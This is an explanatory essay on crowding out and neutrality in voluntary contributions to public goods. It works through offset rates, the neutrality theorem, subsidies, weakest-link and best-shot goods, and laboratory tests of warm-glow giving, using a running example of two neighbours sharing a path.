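# Crowding Out and Neutrality: Do Others Offset a Unilateral Contribution to a Public Good?

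## Public goods, best responses and the offset rate

Crowding out occurs when an increase in one party's contribution to a public good causes other parties to contribute less. For example, when one donor gives more to a library, other donors may give less than they otherwise would. Under some conditions, the decrease is as large as the increase, so the total does not change. Economists call this kind of result neutrality when a transfer or a tax among contributors leaves the total unchanged. The model behind it began in the study of private giving and is now used much more widely. Faias, Moreno-García and Myles (2020), in *Bergstrom, Blume, and Varian*, list military coalitions, global environmental problems and open-source software among its applications.

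A public good benefits everyone in a group whether or not they paid for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* sets out the usual textbook test, which requires the good to be both non-rivalrous and non-excludable. A good is non-rivalrous if one person's use takes nothing away from another's, as with a symphony but not a bowl of rice. It is non-excludable if those who pay for it cannot stop others from using it, as with a streetlight that a neighbour walks home under.

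A contribution is any act that adds to the public good and requires the contributor to give something up. It is often a payment, but it can also be restraint. AI Impacts (2016), a research project on the future of AI, classed nuclear non-proliferation as a "mutual restraint" good because countries supply it by refraining from something. Emitting less is likewise a contribution to a stable climate, and delaying a risky AI system is a contribution to safety, provided the party that holds back gives something up.

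### Two neighbours and a path

Ruth and Tom share a gravel path. Each has £300 to spare this year, and whatever either of them spends on gravel improves the path for both. Suppose their tastes are simple: each wants the money left over for private spending to equal the total that the two of them put into the path. (In the language of the model, each maximises the product of those two amounts.)

Tom's best response is the contribution that serves him best, given what Ruth contributes. If Ruth pays £100, Tom's best response is also £100. He keeps £200 and has a £200 path, and the product is 40,000. If he paid £80 or £120 instead, the product would be 39,600. If Ruth paid nothing, he would pay £150. For any payment *h* by Ruth, his best response is (300 − *h*)/2, and her best response to his payment follows the same rule.

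When both give £100, their contributions form a Nash equilibrium, meaning that each is a best response to the other. In such an equilibrium, no party can do better by changing its own contribution while the others keep theirs the same. *Decisions of Public Goods Game Through the lens of Game Theory* (2025) writes this condition as Πᵢ(gᵢ\*, g₋ᵢ\*) ≥ Πᵢ(gᵢ, g₋ᵢ\*), where Π is a party's payoff, gᵢ is its own contribution, g₋ᵢ is everyone else's, and the stars mark equilibrium contributions.

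The equilibrium is stable, but Tom and Ruth would both be better off if each paid £150. Each would then keep £150 and have a £300 path, for a product of 45,000. They don't reach this outcome acting separately, because each weighs the cost of another bag of gravel only against their own easier walk. Ruth can't bring it about by paying £150 herself, because Tom's best response would be to pay £75.

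### The offset rate

Now let Ruth raise her payment from £100 to £140 and stick to it. Perhaps she has come to care more about the path, or has promised the postman. The offset rate is the share of her extra contribution that others cancel:

offset rate = − (change in others' contributions) ÷ (change in her contribution)

The total therefore rises by her extra contribution multiplied by one minus the offset rate. The size of the increase depends on what kind of neighbour Tom is. In each row below, he starts at £100.

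| Tom's way of deciding | Tom then pays | Total | Offset rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| He pays the same sum every year | £100 | £240 | 0 |
| He balances the path against private spending | £80 | £220 | ½ |
| He wants a £200 path and no better | £60 | £200 | 1 |
| His half of the path is useful only if hers is as good | £140 | £280 | −1 |

An offset rate of zero means that Tom did not react to Ruth's £40 contribution, whether or not he is generous. A neighbour who paid nothing both before and after it is a free rider, someone who enjoys the good at others' expense, but he has offset none of her £40 because he had nothing to withdraw.

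The Tom in the example is the one who balances. Ruth's extra £40 of gravel benefits him much as extra money would, and he cuts his own payment so that he can spend half of the gain privately.

The neighbour with a fixed target comes from *Sequential Provision of Public Goods* (Varian, 1990), which works through the case of two people whose demand for the public good does not depend on their wealth. The second person's best response is max{ḡ₂ − g₁, 0}, where ḡ₂ is what that person would pay alone and g₁ is what the first person pays. Each extra pound from the first person reduces the second person's payment by a pound until that payment reaches zero, after which further increases are not offset. If Ruth raised her payment from £100 to £250, Tom would cut his from £100 to zero, and the path would get £250. He would have offset £100 of her extra £150, a rate of two thirds. So a large increase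 and a small one can have different offset rates even with the same people.

For the last row, suppose a delivery van must cross both Ruth's half of the path and Tom's, so the worse half determines whether it gets through. Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, uses a city wall to draw the same contrast. The builders' efforts add up if the defence depends on the wall's overall strength, but only the smallest effort counts if it depends on the height of the wall's lowest point. In the second case, a builder's best response is to match the other's effort, up to the level at which more safety is no longer worth the extra effort to him. Ruth's improvement therefore gives Tom a reason to improve his half. This is called crowding in, where an increase in one party's contribution causes others to contribute more, and it makes the offset rate negative.

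The van example also shows a limit of the offset rate, which measures only how others react to a contribution, not what the contribution is worth. If Tom left his half as it was, the rate would be zero, but Ruth's £40 would still have achieved nothing.

Rates above 1 are possible in principle, and mean that the total falls when Ruth gives. The balancing Tom's rate stays between 0 and 1 as long as he wants both a better path and more private spending when he is better off, because he then cuts his own contribution by only part of Ruth's gift.

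The offset rate counts only changes that the contribution causes. Suppose a country emits 10 million tonnes less than it had planned, and its neighbour's emissions rise by 6 million the next year. If they would have risen by 6 million anyway, the offset rate is zero. If they would have risen by only 2 million, the other 4 million are a reaction and the rate is 0.4. The observed rise is the same in both cases, so it isn't enough to work out the rate. A rival that carries on as planned may well outweigh someone else's restraint, and that may be a good argument against the restraint, but it is a different argument from saying that the rival will respond by doing more.

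### Who pays for the increase

Ruth paid the extra £40 herself. In the literature on giving, this is an unfunded increase, meaning that the money was not taken from other contributors such as Tom. In a funded increase, the other contributors pay through a tax.

In the earlier example, the balancing Tom and Ruth each pay £100. This time the parish council takes £40 from Tom and spends it on gravel for the path. He now has £260, and Ruth's £100 and the council's £40 give the path £140 before he pays anything. His best response is to pay £60, which leaves £200 for him and £200 for the path, as before. The path still gets £100 from people other than Ruth, so she has no reason to change her payment. Tom's payment falls by the same £40 that the council contributes, so the offset rate is 1.

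The same man with the same tastes cancelled only half of Ruth's gift, because it left him better off and he spent part of the gain on himself. But the tax and the gravel together left him where he had started, so he restored the arrangement he had already judged best.

The theory's famous result, complete offset, applies to funded increases and similar changes. Bergstrom, Blume and Varian (1986), in *On the private provision of public goods*, showed that a small redistribution of wealth among people who already contribute does not change the equilibrium amount of the good, while a larger one can, because it changes who contributes. In the path example, a transfer of £40 from Tom to Ruth would lead her to pay £140 and him £60. Andreoni and Kanbur (2007), in *Twenty surprising years of BBV*, list among that work's surprises the finding that lump-sum taxes on givers (fixed amounts that don't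 depend on what a person does) completely crowd out private contributions when the money goes to the same good.

Neutrality under taxes and transfers does not settle how others will respond to a unilateral contribution, though it is easily taken to show that such contributions are futile. After the transfer, Ruth pays £40 more and Tom £40 less, which an observer could mistake for a gift from Ruth that Tom has cancelled in full. But the extra £40 she pays came from him. A unilateral contribution is an unfunded increase. A country that cuts its own emissions bears the cost itself, as does a company that loses sales by delaying a product.

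Unfunded offsets can still be large. In Varian's fixed-target case, where wealth doesn't affect how much of the good a person wants, the funded and unfunded rates are both 1. The offset rate also depends on the number of contributors. The rate of one half in the path example is for a lane with two houses. If Ruth had nine neighbours who all followed Tom's rule and all contributed, together they would cancel nine tenths of whatever she added, because each would benefit from the extra gravel and contribute a little less.

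Ottoni-Wilhelm, Vesterlund and Xie (2017), in *Why Do People Give?*, measured the funded and the unfunded rate on the same people. They paired each of 85 undergraduates at the University of Pittsburgh with a child whose home had suffered a serious fire. A foundation gave a fixed sum towards books for the child, and the student could add any part of an endowment. Nobody else was giving the child books. In one comparison, the foundation's gift rose from 4 to 10 dollars while the student's endowment fell from 46 to 40, as if a tax on the student had paid for the increase. The students cut their own gifts by about 97 cents for each extra dollar from the foundation, which was not statistically distinguishable from a full dollar. When the foundation's gift rose by the same amount but the endowment stayed at 40 dollars, they cut their gifts by about 64 cents for each extra dollar.

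The gap between the two rates is about what the theory implies. If it arises because the tax makes the giver poorer, it should equal the increase in a giver's own contribution from an extra dollar of income, which was about 32 cents for these students. The experiment isolates one person's response to a fixed outside gift, with no other donors adjusting, so the 64-cent figure can't be used to estimate the offset rate in a large group. The experiment does show how large the error could be if a funded rate were mistaken for an unfunded one.

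### Strategic substitutes and complements

Contributions are strategic substitutes if more by one party makes others want to do less, and strategic complements if it makes them want to do more. *Provision of Public Goods on Networks* (2016) defines the terms by marginal benefit. Extra effort by one party lowers the marginal benefit of its neighbours' effort in the case of substitutes and raises it in the case of complements. For example, a second load of gravel on an already decent path adds less than the first did, while repairing Tom's half of a van route adds more once Ruth has repaired hers. The offset rate is positive with substitutes and negative with complements.

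When contributions are substitutes and each party affects only its neighbors, reactions alternate between decreases and increases along a chain of neighbors. Consider three houses in a row, where each household shares a stretch of path only with the house next door. If the first household buys more gravel, the middle one spends less, which leads the third to spend more. Counting only the middle household's reduction would overstate the offset because it leaves out the third household's increase.

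The distinction also matters for anyone who has to contribute first. Suppose Ruth must commit to a payment before Tom chooses, and she knows that he will reduce his own payment by half of whatever she adds. Because she expects this offset, her best choice is to pay nothing. Tom then pays £150, and the path gets £150 instead of the £200 it would have had if they had chosen at the same time. Varian found more generally that the total is typically smaller when people contribute one after another than when they contribute simultaneously.

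When contributions are complements, the order of moves has the opposite effect. If only the lower part of the wall counts, two builders who choose simultaneously can get stuck at any of a range of low efforts, each matching the other's. Varian shows that if one builds first, the outcome is the highest effort in that range, because the first builder knows the other will match him up to the level that suits whichever builder cares less about the wall.

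So a donor, a NATO member, a government capping emissions and an AI company holding back a system all need to know the same number, the unfunded offset rate. This is how much the others take back in response to each unit that one of them gives up. Estimating it requires separating that response from what the others would have done anyway.

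## The neutrality theorem and its limits

Writing a contributor's budget in a particular way shows why a transfer is completely offset and why a unilateral gift is usually only partly offset. Warr (1983), in *The Private Provision of a Public Good Is Independent of the Distribution of Income*, proved that transfers are neutral for any number of contributors, whatever their tastes. Bergstrom, Blume and Varian then extended the analysis to large transfers and to people who give nothing.

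### How contributors undo a transfer

Each party has wealth *w*, which it splits between private spending *x* and a contribution *g*. It cares about *x* and about *G*, the sum of everyone's contributions, but not about who supplied *G*. Economists call this pure altruism, even if the party wants the public good only for its own use. Let *H* stand for what the others give, so that *G* = *g* + *H*. The party's budget is *x* + *g* = *w*, and adding *H* to both sides gives

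*x* + *G* = *w* + *H*

A party with this budget in effect has *w* + *H* to spend on two goods, except that it can't choose a *G* smaller than *H*, because it can't take back what others gave. Its demand for the public good therefore depends only on the sum *w* + *H*, and a contributor values a pound of its own the same as a pound that someone else has already given.

From here on, Ruth and Tom have smaller sums, £120 each. As before, each maximises *x* times *G*, which means spending half of *w* + *H* on *x* and half on *G*. In equilibrium they both give £40. Each then has a combined budget of £120 + £40 = £160, keeps £80 and has the use of an £80 path.

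If £10 now moves from Tom to Ruth, she has £130 and he has £110. Suppose she gives £50 and he gives £30. Her combined budget is then £130 + £30 and his is £110 + £50. Both are still £160, so neither wants a different path or a different amount of private spending. The path still gets £80.

The general proof needs one assumption, that a richer party wants more of both goods. Let *f* be a contributor's demand for the public good, so that *G* = *f*(*w* + *H*). Because *f* always rises, it can be run backwards: for any total *G* there is exactly one combined budget, *f*⁻¹(*G*), at which that party would choose it. So *w* + *H* = *f*⁻¹(*G*) for every contributor. Add these equations up over all *k* contributors. Each gift appears in everyone's *H* except the giver's own, so the *H*s add up to (*k* − 1)*G*, and

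*W* + (*k* − 1)*G* = Σ *f*ᵢ⁻¹(*G*)

where *W* is the contributors' combined wealth. Individual wealth has dropped out, which is how Faias and colleagues prove the theorem. For Ruth and Tom the equation reads 240 + *G* = 2*G* + 2*G*, so *G* is 80 however they divide the £240, provided both still contribute. Each contributor's private spending is *f*⁻¹(*G*) − *G*, which doesn't change either, so the gift has to absorb the whole transfer.

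Warr argued against the common assumption that moving income towards people who contribute more of each extra pound would raise the total. Suppose Ruth is keener on the path than Tom and wants it to be worth twice her private spending. She then gives £72 and he gives £24, for a £96 path. With the other's payment fixed, Ruth would put two thirds of an extra pound into gravel and Tom would put in half. If £10 moves from Tom to Ruth, she ends up giving £82 and he gives £14, so the path still gets £96. The common assumption wrongly implies a small improvement because it holds each person's *H* fixed while their wealth changes.

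Some of the theorem's other implications are harder to believe. If contributors have the same tastes, they all spend the same amount privately, however unequal their wealth. Ruth, with £130, and Tom, with £110, both keep £80. Faias and colleagues add that a contributor gains as much when another contributor receives an extra pound as when he receives it himself. Bernheim (1986) concluded in *On the Voluntary and Involuntary Provision of Public Goods* that the assumption about motives has untenable implications, and researchers later took up this complaint in laboratory experiments.

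### Taxes, and people who give nothing

A tax that pays for the public good works like a transfer, as the council's tax on Tom did. Once taxpayers cut their gifts by the amount they paid in tax, every contributor's combined budget is the same as before.

Transfers are also neutral when they are earmarked for the public good. If Tom gives Ruth £10 that she may spend only on gravel, he cuts his own purchase from £40 to £30, she adds the £10 to her usual £40, and the path still gets £80. Sanyal (2019), in *A Note on 'Neutrality Theorem' In Private Provision of Pure Public Good*, shows that this holds even if the recipient gives nothing of her own, as long as the donor contributed before the transfer and still does afterwards.

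Neutrality fails when a tax takes more from someone than they were giving. Suppose the council takes £60 each from Ruth and Tom. Each would like to cut their gift by £60 but was giving only £40, so both gifts fall to zero and the path gets £120. Both are better off, since 60 × 120 = 7,200 exceeds the original 80 × 80 = 6,400. Andreoni and Bergstrom (1996), in *Do government subsidies increase the private supply of public goods?*, warn against dismissing this limit as a technicality. In a large economy, voluntary gifts fall far short of the efficient amount, so a government that taxed enough to close the gap would be well outside the range where neutrality holds.

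Neutrality also fails when a transfer is large. If £50 moves from Tom to Ruth, she has £170 and he has £70. He then gives nothing, she gives £85, and the path gets £5 more than before. Reversing the transfer would equalise their wealth but make the path worse, which is one of the surprises on Andreoni and Kanbur's list.

Money from people who weren't contributing also increases the public good, though contributors may offset part of it. Mina lives further along the path and has £60. With these tastes she would contribute only if her wealth exceeded the value of the path, so she gives nothing. If the council takes £30 from her and spends it on gravel, Ruth and Tom each cut their gifts by £10, and the value of the path rises from £80 to £90. They offset only two thirds of the £30 because *W* has not fallen. The result would be the same if the council gave Mina's £30 to Ruth in cash.

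Faias and colleagues describe a result by Cornes and Sandler in which a transfer from non-contributors to a contributor can leave everyone better off. Suppose one household has £120 and ten others have £50 each, all with Ruth's tastes. Only the rich household gives, and it gives £60. If each of the others hands it £1, the rich household has £130 and gives £65. Each poorer household's utility rises from 50 × 60 = 3,000 to 49 × 65 = 3,185, and the rich household gains as well. None of the ten would do this alone, because £1 would add only 50 pence to the path.

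### The offset formula

Tom's combined budget also explains why he offsets only half of an unfunded gift. If Ruth commits to £60 instead of £40, his combined budget rises to £120 + £60 = £180, so he wants a £90 path and gives £30, which cancels £10 of her extra £20. Neutrality doesn't apply because the theorem assumes that every contributor is free to adjust, and Ruth has committed to a fixed amount.

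The rule for larger groups follows in the same way. Suppose *n* people each have wealth *w* and the same tastes, and one of them commits to giving *c*. Each of the others wants private spending equal to *G*, and so gives *w* − *G*. Adding up the gifts,

*G* = *c* + (*n* − 1)(*w* − *G*), so *G* = [*c* + (*n* − 1)*w*] ÷ *n*

Each extra unit of *c* therefore raises the total by 1/*n*, and the offset rate is 1 − 1/*n*. The rate is 50% with two contributors, 80% with five, and 90% with ten.

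The offset part of the gift leaves the other contributors with more money for themselves. If one of ten contributors gives an extra £10, total spending on the path rises by £1 and each of the other nine has £1 more for private spending. Whether that is a failure depends on what the giver wanted.

The same steps work for other tastes. Cornes and Hartley (2007), in *Weak links, good shots and other public good games*, describe each party by a replacement function, *r*(*G*), which is the amount that party gives in any equilibrium where the total is *G*. In the example, *r*(*G*) = *w* − *G*. In general the total satisfies *G* = *c* + Σ *r*ⱼ(*G*), with the sum running over everyone except the party that has committed. Differentiating gives the effect of one more unit:

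d*G*/d*c* = 1 ÷ [1 − Σ *r*ⱼ′(*G*)]

Cornes and Hartley show that *r* falls as *G* rises, for anyone who is contributing. Each *r*′ is therefore negative and the effect lies between zero and one. How steeply *r* falls depends on *a*, the share of an extra pound of combined budget that a party wants to put into the public good. The slope is 1 − 1/*a*, which is −1 in the example, where *a* is one half. If all *n* contributors have the same *a*, the total rises by *a* ÷ [*a* + (*n* − 1)(1 − *a*)] per unit. The offset rates are then:

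| Share *a* of an extra pound wanted for the public good | 2 contributors | 10 contributors | 100 contributors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10% | 50% | 92% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 90% | 99% |
| 0.1 | 90% | 99% | 99.9% |

The offset rate depends heavily on tastes when there are two contributors, but it is high for almost any tastes when there are a hundred. The Pittsburgh students who gave to children after a fire cut their own giving by 64 cents for each extra dollar from the foundation. If ten people who responded like that contributed to the same good and one of them gave an extra dollar, the other nine would together give about 94 cents less.

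But *n* counts contributors, not beneficiaries, so a good that benefits a hundred people but has two contributors belongs in the first column. This may be the more typical case. Faias and colleagues cite a result by Andreoni that only the richest give when the number of potential contributors is large. In the path example, 99 people with £120 each would together provide a path worth £118.80, so a hundredth person with £118 would contribute nothing.

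### The advantage of moving first

Why would anyone commit to giving more? In the earlier example, moving first led Ruth to give nothing, and the algebra shows why. If she chooses *c* first, Tom responds with (120 − *c*)/2 and the path gets (120 + *c*)/2, so she maximises

(120 − *c*) × (120 + *c*)/2 = (14,400 − *c*²)/2

which is highest when *c* is zero. Tom then gives £60 and the path gets £60 instead of £80. Ruth's score rises from 6,400 to 7,200 and Tom's falls to 3,600.

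When Ruth and Tom choose at the same time, the last pound of Ruth's £40 is just worth giving, because it adds a whole pound to the path. Once she takes Tom's reaction into account, that pound adds only 50 pence, so she withholds it and the pound before it. Varian's general result about sequential giving rests on this reasoning. A party that commits to a larger contribution must therefore want something that the model's version of self-interest leaves out. For example, it may now value the good more than it used to, or it may hope to change the others' minds. The offset formula describes how the others respond, whatever the motive.

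Transfers can also be neutral in the sequential game, and Sanyal lists this case among the theorem's extensions. If £20 moves from Tom to Ruth, she commits to £20, he gives £40, and the path still gets £60. If £20 moves from Ruth to Tom instead, the transfer isn't neutral, because Ruth has no gift to cut. Tom gives £70, and the path gets £10 more.

In *Sequential versus simultaneous contributions to public goods*, Gächter, Nosenzo and colleagues (2009) tested the game in a laboratory, using payoffs that made demand for the public good independent of wealth. In one version, people contributed less in total when they gave in sequence than when they gave simultaneously, as the theory predicts. But the split between the two players was less extreme than predicted, and first movers did not get the predicted advantage. Second movers don't always seem to make up for a first mover's low contribution.

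### Unequal productivity, prices and several goods

The proof adds up pounds, which works only if a pound buys the same amount of the public good whoever spends it. Suppose Ruth's cousin owns a quarry and she gets £1.25 worth of gravel for every pound. In equilibrium she spends £48, Tom spends £30, and the path gets gravel worth £90. If £12 is then transferred from Tom to Ruth, she spends £59.20, he spends £17, and the path gets gravel worth £91. The total rises because it depends on wealth weighted by productivity, and the transfer gives more money to Ruth, who gets more gravel per pound. Sanyal names three papers from 1995 and 1996 that reject neutrality on these grounds. However, Tom still responds to a unilateral gift as before, cutting his own contribution by 50 pence for each extra pound's worth of gravel from Ruth.

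Neutrality can also fail when relative prices change. Bergstrom, Blume and Varian's model has one private good and a constant cost of producing the public one, so contributors cannot change relative prices. With several private goods, even a transfer between two non-contributors can change contributions. If one of them then buys less bread and the other buys more wine, prices shift and make contributors slightly richer or poorer, so they adjust their gifts. Faias and colleagues report that, in work by Villanacci and Zenginobuz, transferring money from non-contributors to contributors can reduce the public good for this reason, whereas with a single private good it always increases it. With several private goods, a government that taxes people and buys inputs for the public good can also affect the outcome, because its purchases change prices.

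Transfers of money among contributors stay neutral in that work, but only because each contributor takes prices as given. *Voluntary Contributions to a Public Good* drops this assumption and finds that neutrality fails even among countries with identical technology, preferences and resources. Price-taking is a reasonable assumption for a household buying gravel, but much less so for a large country, whose contribution may be big enough to move world prices.

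Warr noted that his proof does not carry over directly to several public goods. Adding up the budgets removes one fewer equation than there are people. With one public good, it removes the same number of unknowns, but with two it removes twice as many, so the numbers of equations and unknowns no longer match. Cornes and Itaya, whose result Faias and colleagues describe, later proved that neutrality still holds if a chain of shared goods connects the donors and the transfer doesn't break it. Suppose one person gives to a library, a second to both the library and a park, and a third only to the park. If money moves from the first to the third, the first gives less to the library, the second shifts money from the park to the library, and the third gives more to the park, so both totals stay the same.

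Neutrality also fails if people enjoy the act of giving itself, the "warm glow" that laboratory experiments have tried to measure.

### Subsidies

A government can pay people to contribute instead of contributing for them. Whether this works depends on how it raises the money. In the version Andreoni and Bergstrom favour, the government refunds a fraction of every gift and divides the cost among taxpayers in fixed shares. If the council refunds half of what Ruth and Tom spend on gravel and charges each of them half of the bill, a pound's worth of gravel costs Ruth 75 pence, because she gets 50 pence back and her tax rises by 25 pence. In equilibrium, each gives £48, gets £24 back and pays £24 in tax. The refund and the tax cancel out, but the path gets £96 instead of £80 because the scheme lowers the price of giving another pound.

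Andreoni and Bergstrom prove that in this version a higher subsidy rate always increases the supply of the public good, as long as people want more of both goods when they are richer. The proof doesn't require everyone to contribute.

A small change in the scheme removes the effect. Suppose the council charges each person a fixed £30, refunds half of their gifts, and spends whatever is left on gravel. If Ruth gives an extra pound, it costs her 50 pence, but the council refunds the other 50 pence and so buys 50 pence less gravel. She therefore pays 50 pence for 50 pence of gravel, as she would with no subsidy. Each person gives £20 and gets £10 back, the council spends its remaining £40 on the path, and the total is £80 again. Andreoni had published this version in 1988. Bernheim had earlier reached a similar conclusion for taxes on earnings, in a model where people decide how much to work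 before they decide how much to give. Andreoni and Bergstrom show that both results no longer hold once someone's tax exceeds what they would have given voluntarily.

Contributors can also subsidise each other without a government. If Ruth and Tom each agree to pay half the cost of the other's gravel, a pound's worth of gravel costs either of them 50 pence and the path gets £120, the amount that suits them both best. Varian showed that two contributors can both gain from such mutual subsidies, and Faias and colleagues cite a more recent proof that small matching grants always benefit everyone when all parties contribute. Ruth's unconditional £20 gave Tom a reason to cut back, but a promise to match his spending gives him a reason to spend more.

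### Weakest-link and best-shot goods

Everything so far assumes that contributions add up. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, described two other ways in which they can combine. The level of a weakest-link good is the smallest contribution, as with the delivery van's route. The level of a best-shot good is the largest, as when many people pursue a single prize and it is enough for one of them to win it. Hirshleifer found that the shortfall from voluntary giving is milder than usual for weakest-link goods and worse for best-shot goods. The path example, with £120 each, agrees:

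| How the two contributions combine | Level in equilibrium | Level best for both if they share the cost equally |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 80 | 120 |
| Smallest counts | Anything from 0 to 60 | 60 |
| Largest counts | 60 | 120 |

On the van's route, Ruth and Tom could be stuck at £40 each, with a score of 80 × 40 = 3,200. Tom will match Ruth up to £60. If she commits to £60, both score 60 × 60 = 3,600, so leading benefits Ruth as well as Tom. Transfers are not neutral here, because moving £20 from Tom to Ruth lowers the most he is willing to spend from £60 to £50 and so worsens the best path they can reach.

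Hirshleifer expected people to settle on the best of the possible outcomes. Cornes and Hartley doubt this, partly because experiments have not supported it. They also treat the weakest-link good as the limit of a series of goods in which smaller contributions count for more and more. In the path example, this approach selects a level of £40 for two people and about £11 for ten, although £60 is possible in both cases. So with more links, a leader may have more to gain but needs more people to follow.

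Best-shot goods behave very differently. Suppose Ruth and Tom can each put up a lamp at their shared gate, and only the brighter one makes any difference. Each would spend £60 if they expected no lamp from the other, and nothing if they expected the other to spend more than £30. There are two equilibria, and in each, one person buys a £60 lamp and the other enjoys it for free.

Suppose Tom has the lamp and Ruth commits to buying a £40 one. Tom gives his up, because keeping his £60 lamp would score 60 × 60 = 3,600 and giving it up scores 120 × 40 = 4,800. Her £40 contribution has displaced his £60 one, an offset rate of 1.5, and the gate is darker than before she contributed. If she had spent £20, Tom would have kept his lamp and hers would have added nothing. If she had spent £70, he would have dropped out and the gate would have been only £10 brighter.

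Cornes and Hartley show that a transfer can leave both parties better off if it goes to the right person. With these sums, if Tom is the one buying the lamp and he gives Ruth £60, she has £180 and buys a £90 lamp herself. His score rises from 3,600 to 5,400, and hers from 7,200 to 8,100. The transfer also settles who should buy the lamp, since Tom now has too little money for buying it to be worthwhile.

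*An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*, by Harrison and Hirshleifer, reports laboratory games in which players moved in turn. As predicted, players free rode least when the smallest contribution determined the level of the public good and most when the largest did.

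## Laboratory tests of crowding out

Critics of the neutrality theorem accepted the algebra but objected that it implied too much. In *Is Everything Neutral?*, Bernheim and Bagwell (1988) applied the same reasoning to families. Suppose Ruth's son marries Tom's daughter, and both parents send the couple money. The couple's comfort is then a public good, and a transfer between Ruth and Tom changes nothing. If another of Tom's children has married into a third family, transfers between Ruth and that family's parents can also cancel out, as they did along the chain from the library to the park.

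Marriages link many families in this way. Bernheim and Bagwell showed that if everyone in such a network gave as the model assumes, public redistribution, distortionary taxes and even prices would have no effect. Because taxes and prices clearly do have effects, Bernheim and Bagwell concluded that the model doesn't describe the world even approximately.

Andreoni (1988), in *Privately provided public goods in a large economy*, raised a problem closer to ordinary charity. In the model, the share of people who give shrinks towards zero as the population grows. With the tastes in the path example and wealth spread evenly between nothing and £100, about 44 out of 1,000 neighbours would contribute, but only about 1,400 out of a million. *Charitable Giving* (Andreoni and Payne, 2013) lists the prediction that only a tiny share of the population gives as one of the model's absurd conclusions.

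### Warm glow

Andreoni's answer was to change the motive. In *Giving with Impure Altruism* (1989), he assumed that people also get a private benefit from their own act of giving, which he called a warm glow. This adds a third concern to the pure altruist's two, private spending *x* and the total *G*:

*U* = *u*(*x*, *G*, *g*)

The gift *g* counts twice, once as part of *G* and once on its own. Somebody else's pound adds to *G* but gives the giver no warm glow, so it is only an imperfect substitute for the giver's own. In *Impure Altruism and Donations to Public Goods*, Andreoni (1990) included social pressure, guilt and sympathy among the possible reasons for giving. Andreoni and Payne say the name "warm glow" is deliberately a little pejorative, to remind readers that the third term, *g*, is a black box.

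With the extra term, people only partly offset a contribution funded by taxing them. Suppose Ruth and Tom have £120 each and maximise the product of three amounts: the money they keep, the value of the path and their own voluntary gift. In equilibrium each gives £72 and keeps £48, and the path gets £144. The council then taxes each of them £54 and spends the money on gravel for the path. If both cut their gifts by £54, each would still keep £48 and the path would still get £144, so pure altruists would stop there. But Ruth and Tom would each be giving only £18 voluntarily, and at that level giving another pound adds a lot of satisfaction. They settle on £36 each, and the path gets £180, including the tax money. Gifts have fallen by £36 for every £54 of tax, an offset rate of two thirds.

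Konow (2006), in *Mixed Feelings*, derived what a single giver should do under each motive, both when the giver pays for the increase through a tax and when the money comes from elsewhere:

| What the giver cares about | Offset of a funded increase | Offset of an unfunded increase |
|---|---|---|
| Only the outcome (pure altruism) | Complete | Partial |
| The outcome and their own gift (impure altruism) | Partial | Partial |
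| Only their own gift (pure warm glow) | Partial | None |

People in the last row ignore what others give, but they still cut their gifts after a tax because the tax leaves them poorer. So if givers offset only part of a tax-funded increase, that rules out pure altruism but doesn't show that they care about the outcome at all.

Some experiments have tested for warm glow directly. Andreoni and Payne describe one by Crumpler and Grossman in which each dollar a subject gave to a charity replaced a dollar from the experimenter, so giving could not change what the charity received. Even so, 57% of subjects gave. Korenok, Millner and Razzolini (2011) report in *Impure Altruism in Dictators’ Giving* that the subjects gave 20% of their money. In a similar experiment by Tonin and Vlassopoulos, a charity received £15 whatever the subjects did, but subjects could have more of it credited to them by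 working harder. This offer made people work harder.

Harbaugh, Mayr and Burghart measured brain activity while money from a $100 fee went to charity, sometimes with the subject's approval and sometimes without it, as with a tax. The signs of pleasure were stronger when the subject had chosen to give, although the charity got the same amount. Subjects also preferred larger involuntary donations to smaller ones, which suggests that they cared about the outcome too. But when Konow used questionnaires to measure people's mood before and after they divided some money, giving was associated with good feelings in some settings and bad feelings in others.

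### Andreoni's tax experiment

Even if a warm glow exists, it might be too weak to affect the offset. Andreoni (1993) tested this in *An Experimental Test of the Public-Goods Crowding-Out Hypothesis*, under conditions he designed to favour complete crowding out. Contributions went to a fund that paid money to other students, not to a charity or other worthy cause.

The subjects were 108 economics undergraduates, who played in groups of three. In each round, every player had seven tokens and decided how many to put into the group's fund. A printed table showed what a player would earn for each combination of their own contribution and their partners' total. If players cared only about money, the equilibrium was three tokens each, which paid everyone 61 cents. At six tokens each, everyone would have earned 109 cents, but any one of them could have earned more by contributing less.

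In the tax version, each player had to put in at least two tokens. Andreoni removed the choices of zero and one from the table and relabelled the rest, so that "zero" meant two tokens. The equilibrium was still three tokens each, two compulsory and one voluntary. Complete crowding out would therefore mean that voluntary contributions fell by two tokens and the total stayed the same.

Each player played 20 rounds, joining a new group after every four. The main comparison is between 36 students who played without the tax and 36 who played with it. The untaxed students contributed 2.78 tokens on average, while the taxed students contributed 3.35, including the compulsory two. Total contributions were thus 0.57 tokens per person higher with the tax, but voluntary giving was 1.43 tokens lower, which offset 71.5% of the two-token tax.

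Part of that rise is mechanical, because the tax ruled out choices of zero and one token, which made up about 9% and 7% of the untaxed students' choices. If those students had raised each of these choices to two and changed nothing else, their average would have been about 3.04, which accounts for a little under half of the 0.57. Andreoni therefore also compared the higher choices. Taxed students played four tokens or more 38.9% of the time, compared with 25.6% for untaxed students. The compulsory minimum can't explain that difference, because players who care only about money should give less when their partners are forced to give more.

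He also checked whether the smaller table had affected people's choices. One group of 18 saw the full-size table with the forbidden cells left blank, and contributed an average of 3.35 tokens. Another 18 faced the tax with extra rows and columns added to their table, and contributed 3.50. Both figures are close to the ordinary tax group's. Confusion also seems unlikely to explain the results, since 87.5% of the students who answered two questions about the most profitable move got both right.

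The tax raised contributions less in the last round of each group's time together, when a generous choice could no longer encourage partners to be generous later. Contributions in those rounds averaged 2.63 tokens without the tax and 2.95 with it, so the offset rate rose to 84%. In two of the five final rounds, the two groups contributed almost the same amount. Strategy among repeat partners, or slow learning, may therefore account for some of the extra giving attributed to warm glow.

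### Tests with other designs

In *An experimental test of the crowding out hypothesis*, Bolton and Katok (1998) questioned whether Andreoni's game could identify motives. Suppose each player wants to maximise whichever is lower, their own earnings or the average earnings of their two partners. These players are pure altruists, since they care only about the outcome. But three, four and five tokens each are all equilibria for them, with or without the tax. Depending on which equilibria the players reach, the tax could appear to crowd out two tokens, crowd out none, or even crowd in two.

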